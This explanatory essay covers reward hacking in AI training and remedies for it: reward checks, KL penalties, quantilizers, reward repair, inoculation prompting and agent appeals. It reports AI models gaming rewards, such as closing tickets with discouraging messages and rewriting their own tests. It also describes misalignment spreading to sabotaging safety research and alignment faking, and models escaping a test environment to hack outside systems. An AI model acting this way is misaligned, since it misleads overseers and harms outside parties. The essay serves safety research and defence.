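Suppose a company trains an agent to answer customers and rewards it for reducing the number of open support tickets. The designer first writes down the intended objective without mentioning tickets: customers' problems get solved, and any problem the agent can't solve reaches a person who can. Everyone who later judges an attack on the reward can then compare it with this objective.

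The designer then lists the easiest ways to reduce the count, starting with those that need no skill, and adds a check for each. The last column lists honest work that the check might penalise.

| Cheap way to score | First check | Honest work at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closing tickets unread | Subtract 1 for each ticket the customer reopens | A solved ticket that the customer reopens to ask something new |
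| Marking tickets as duplicates | Give credit only if a judge finds the same problem in both | Real duplicates in very different words |
| Refunding everybody | Set a weekly limit on refunds | Refunds for a faulty batch of products |
| Hiding the contact form | Give the agent no access to the website | None, if the job doesn't include editing the site |
| Passing every hard ticket to another team | Count a ticket as open until somebody solves it | Correctly passing on a legal complaint |

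A quick calculation shows whether a check is strong enough. Suppose an honest agent solves 60 of 100 tickets and passes the other 40 to staff, so it earns 60. Under the original reward, closing all 100 unread earns 100. If 30 customers reopen their tickets and a reopened ticket earns nothing, closing everything still earns 70. Subtracting 1 more for each reopened ticket lowers that to 40, which is less than the honest agent earns.

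Next, the designer attacks the new version, preferably with a model that can read the scoring code. The attacker might close every ticket with a polite message saying that the team is investigating and that reopening the ticket will delay the answer. If only 10 customers reopen theirs, this earns 90 − 10 = 80, and the exploit is ahead again. A larger penalty would help only until the attacker found a more discouraging message. The check fails because it measures complaints, while the intended objective is to solve customers' problems.

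A better check is for staff to inspect closed tickets, giving 1 for a solved problem and −1 for an unsolved one. If they inspect a random one in ten after the tickets are closed and count each result ten times, the average reward is the same as for a full inspection, though it varies more. The polite message now loses points unless it also fools the staff, so the next attack should aim to fool them.

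After each change, the designer confirms that honest work still passes. The designer can replay old tickets that employees handled well, including unusual ones such as real duplicates, justified refunds and spam that deserved no answer. Somebody should also handle new tickets honestly without seeing the old solutions, in case the check blocks a method nobody had used. If 5 of 100 good solutions fail, the designer should see whether the five have something in common. Scattered failures slow down learning, but if all five are refunds, the agent may learn never to give refunds.

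Finally, the designer holds back one test, using it neither in the reward nor to choose between patches. For example, staff could phone a random group of customers a month later and ask whether their problem was solved. If the reward rises while the share of satisfied customers falls, the designer stops training and looks for the exploit. If the designer used the calls to pick the best of twenty versions of the reward, the calls would no longer be an independent test, and the designer would need a new one.

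## When does it help to change something other than the metric?

Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, however carefully a designer attacks and repairs the reward, so designers can also change other parts of the process. They can limit how far training moves the policy, treat the written reward as uncertain, or use people's choices to correct it. They can change what a model learns from an exploit, or give it an honest way to stop when it can't do a task.

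### Staying close to the original model

A KL penalty charges a policy for drifting from the model it started as. If training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this drift, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 7 times what it was under $\pi_0$ when $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times when $\beta=0.2$.

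An exploit and an honest answer with the same score get the same boost. Suppose a verifier gives 1 or 0, and a quarter of the original model's accepted answers to some question are exploits. Under this formula, a quarter of accepted answers will still be exploits after training, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes the more general point that a penalty that uses only the policy and the verifier can't guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct answers.

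A very strong KL penalty also holds back improvements. *ARMOR* (2026) raised $\beta$ to 1.0 as a stress test and found that it acted as a uniform penalty on every departure from the original model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy. Some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty, partly because good long reasoning may need to differ greatly from the original model's output.

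### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then produce a few answers with enormous errors and leave the rest unchanged.

The table shows two such policies, each of which makes errors above a certain size more common. The last two columns give the KL divergence from the original model, first for a heavy tail, where the original chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and then for a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$. Both policies add about 15 points to the average reward with the heavy tail and about 10 with the light one.

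| Errors above | New share of answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, gaining 10 points of undeserved reward takes about 10 units of KL in both rows. With a heavy tail, the KL needed for the same gain falls towards zero as the policy moves to larger and rarer errors. The reward can therefore grow without limit while nearly all answers stay the same, and so does the average quality.

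The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of the models scored too highly, the best result was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead return the best of a million ordinary answers.

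Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty keeps improving true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on average ones. Its errors cancel out at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to average answers with large positive errors, so selecting hard enough for score brings quality back to average.

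One fix is to cap the reward, since a reward with a maximum can't have a heavy tail. This suits a pass-or-fail test but not every task. If a trading program's reward stops rising at a certain profit, the program gets nothing extra for gains beyond it. If the designer also limits the penalty for losses, a huge loss counts no more than one at the limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits how much extreme scores can reshape the policy.

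### Quantilizers and early stopping

A quantilizer limits optimisation more directly. It ranks the original model's possible answers by proxy score and samples one from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. No answer can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. So if the original model's answers do an average harm of $c$, the quantilizer's answers do an average harm of at most $c/q$, even if the proxy overrates the harmful ones.

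With $q=0.01$, an exploit that the original model would use once in a million answers can appear at most once in 10,000. But if the original model already exploits the reward 1 percent of the time, and those answers score highest, every answer the quantilizer gives will be an exploit. The method also limits rare good answers, so it would suit a Go program that must avoid disasters better than one that must find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

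A smaller $q$ isn't always better. Kwa and colleagues also studied this kind of selection, in which a system accepts any answer that scores above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its starting level, because almost all the answers above it got there through scoring errors.

Early stopping limits the length of training instead. In the rubric experiments, it would have worked better than dropping criteria at random, but the designer has to know when quality peaks. Wahi points out that quality may start to fall while the proxy score is still rising, so the designer needs evidence that training hasn't used. Keeping the change to the model small doesn't guarantee safety either. When the proxy in Wahi's example overrated the most common answer, the true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04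 while the proxy reached 0.87, even with a method that could change the original probabilities in only one restricted way.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these limits still take the written reward at face value. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that people tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind:

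$$P(\hat R\mid R)\propto e^{\beta J_R(\pi_{\hat R})}$$

$R$ is a possible true reward, and $\hat R$ is the reward the designer wrote. $\pi_{\hat R}$ is the behaviour that $\hat R$ produces in the settings the designer considered, and $J_R$ is how good that behaviour is if $R$ is the true reward. $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

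Suppose the designers of the CoastRunners score had pictured only tracks without a lagoon, where a boat that finishes the race also hits plenty of targets. Given their score, it would then be about equally likely that they want targets hit or that they want the race finished. On a track with a lagoon, suppose finishing is worth 100 under either goal, while circling is worth 120 if the goal is to hit targets and 0 if it is to finish. An agent that takes the score literally will circle, but one that gives each goal a probability of one half will finish, because the expected value of circling is 60 and that of finishing is 100.

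This partly answers Christiano's objection to maximising an explicitly defined quantity, because the boat no longer maximises the score as written. But someone still has to supply a list of possible objectives that includes the right one. The assumption about designers can also fail. OpenAI's researchers actually trained their boat on the track with the lagoon, so a program that assumed they had chosen a good score for that track would treat the circling as evidence that they wanted it.

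### Learning a correction from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, deal with cases like this, where the written reward already leads to bad behaviour. They keep that reward and add a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

Each round trains a policy on the current reward. A person then judges whether its behaviour is better or worse than that of a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. The method fits $g$ to all the comparisons so far, and the next round starts with the corrected reward.

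Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, so the method favours small, targeted ones. It discourages changes where the written reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the score of the behaviour people rejected over raising the score of the one they chose. In the boat race, it would lower the score for circling before raising the score for a slow but legitimate lap. Both preferences weaken over the rounds, in case the written reward's fault is that it underrates good behaviour.

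Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. At that point, the repaired reward is consistent with every comparison people made between the two. The trained policy is optimal under that reward, so its behaviour scores at least as high as the reference policy's, which means people can't have ranked it lower.

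The proof assumes that people never make mistakes, that they judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible, and that they compare every pair of outcomes. Its guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor. A separate theorem limits the total loss over many rounds, but the researchers didn't test the version it applies to, which adds extra exploration.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks.

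| Task | What the written reward gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | It ignores the political cost of lockdowns |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | It puts the cost of treatment ahead of health |
| Controlling some of the cars on a motorway | It rewards average speed, so the cars block a slip road |
| Watering tomatoes | Standing at the sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered |

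After two corrections, the method beat every rival on three of the four tasks and matched the best rival on the fourth, the motorway. It eventually beat the reference policy on all four, and its results were still competitive when the reference policy acted at random. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward and made random errors, so the experiments did not test how well real people would do and did not exactly match the conditions of the proof. On the insulin task, longer training on the finished reward eventually made the policy worse again.

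That decline resembles what happened when Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model once and the policy then learned new ways to exploit it. A correction covers only the behaviour that people have compared, so it probably needs updating for as long as training continues.

### Permitting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place and changes the training prompt to ask for the exploit. Prompts used after training don't mention it. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when asked, rather than in general.

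*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) tested this by training models to imitate flawed examples. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed a visible test by returning a fixed value. With two of four inoculation prompts, a small model trained only on these programs wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It could still learn syntax and answer format from the flawed examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt.

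The wording of the prompt matters. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its later sycophancy, while "respond as if" was much less effective. The prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training were generally best at preventing it afterwards. This complicates reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples, because an effective prompt may also make it cheat sooner and more often.

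The reason to accept more cheating in training is to prevent the wider effects that learning to cheat can have. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models trained in its own production coding environments after they read documents about possible hacks. The models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere, sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious people, and pretending to share their developers' aims. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the study: preventing the hacking, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies tested at stopping the misalignment from spreading.

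Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They gave it hints about how to cheat and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest program would fail. The runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly 100 percent of the time. Those without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment, where higher is worse. Runs with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

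They then tried to deliver the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion would have thought the treatment had worked.

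Other results are also less encouraging for inoculation prompts. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained several open models and saw consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment. A prompt that asked for hacking led to the highest average misalignment, though they say the differences were too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, still gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts, some of them harmless, and ordinary tests can miss this misalignment.

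In Countdown-Code, the puzzle environment where a model can rewrite its own test, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation almost ended cheating once they removed the instruction. But the share of puzzles the model really solved fell early in training and only partly recovered. Penalties for tampering did better on this measure, as did removing the cheating examples before training. This makes sense, because a model that spends its training rewriting tests gets little practice at arithmetic.

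The comparison favours penalties because cheats in Countdown-Code are easy to detect. Khalifa and colleagues also didn't measure the broader misalignment that inoculation is mainly meant to prevent. When a designer can easily detect or remove an exploit, doing so is better than permitting it. Inoculation makes more sense for the exploits that remain.

### Giving the agent a way to object

Sometimes the task is at fault. If a task needs a file that nobody supplied, honest work can't get any reward, so cheating is the best option if it has some chance of success. Jose and Stastny created this situation on purpose with their wrong tests, but developers also create it by accident. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on tasks that they apparently couldn't complete as set.

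One proposal is to let the agent appeal. It stops work, names a specific fault in the task or the verifier, and attaches checkable evidence, such as a directory listing that shows a required file is missing. A separate model reviews the appeal and passes hard cases to a more powerful reviewer, with a person as the final reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the developers fix the task or discard the attempt. Otherwise, the agent receives the ordinary reward.

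To discourage frivolous appeals, the agent also states the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed, and the designer scores this forecast with the Brier rule:

$$S=-(p-o)^2$$

The outcome $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the real chance of success is 80 percent, saying 80 percent earns −0.16 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.20. Over many appeals, the agent does best by giving its honest estimate.

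Honest forecasts don't guarantee useful appeals. An agent that files a hopeless appeal and gives it no chance of success gets a perfect score of 0, but reviewers still have to read it. An appeal with an even chance of success scores −0.25, the worst average for an honest forecast, although a reviewer's opinion may be most valuable in borderline cases. An agent can avoid the risk of a negative score by never appealing.

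The proposal is meant to discourage silence by asking the agent for a forecast at random moments, whether or not it wants to appeal, and by planting some tasks known to be impossible. But an agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those.

An agent could also create its own grounds for appeal. If an upheld appeal cancels a bad result, an agent failing a hard task could delete a file and report it missing. Reviewers should therefore check a fresh copy of the task, not the agent's workspace. A subtler risk is that training rewards persuasive appeals over correct ones, which would teach the agent to fool the reviewer.

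Cursor's model learned to ask needless clarifying questions, which suggests that these worries are realistic. Cursor changed the reward instead of banning questions, and that is probably the right approach to appeals too. The appeal system is still only a design, though some developers already have a judge check unsolved tasks for faults.

### Can patching keep up?

Appeals remove one reason to cheat, but the reward will still have gaps. Some people expect patching to fail in the long run because agents are getting more tools and longer tasks, which create more possible exploits. Training is also getting better at finding exploits much faster than people are getting better at patching them. In Rajan's tests of programming tasks, for example, a newer model could exploit more than twice as many of the same tasks as an older one.

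The defence can be automated too, as in the hacker-fixer loop, where the fixers should improve along with the attackers. Defenders also have some advantages. They can keep a record of every past exploit, while a policy in training retains only what changed its weights. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and a verifier doesn't have to be perfect as long as cheating is harder than doing the work.

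But equal ability doesn't give the two sides equal information. A policy can collect as much feedback from the reward as its computing power allows. A defender needs to know which high-scoring answers people would reject, and that knowledge ultimately comes from people. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this limit. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, only one of which is correct. If the other kind were correct instead, the verifier would still accept both, so the training record would be the same. Any adjustment based on that record that suppresses the wrong answers in the first case would therefore suppress the correct ones in the second, however intelligent the defender is.

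The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible idea of correctness, but real defenders have information beyond the verdicts. A language model can already identify replacing a test file as cheating, yet in many recorded exploits the reward made no use of such information. Audits, which check whether a sample of the accepted answers is really correct, can also provide extra information. In an experiment by the same researchers, adding audits to a language model's training made exploits rarer and correct answers more common.

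Patching therefore loses if people write the patches by hand, or if automated defenders learn only from the verifier they are defending. Defenders can keep pace with matched attackers as long as new judgements about real work keep arriving and the defenders can generalise from them. Nobody knows how many judgements that would take. An auditor can settle a doubtful case involving a matrix multiplication program in seconds, but an expert may need days to assess a research project that an agent has worked on for weeks, and two experts may disagree about whether the agent's shortcuts were acceptable.
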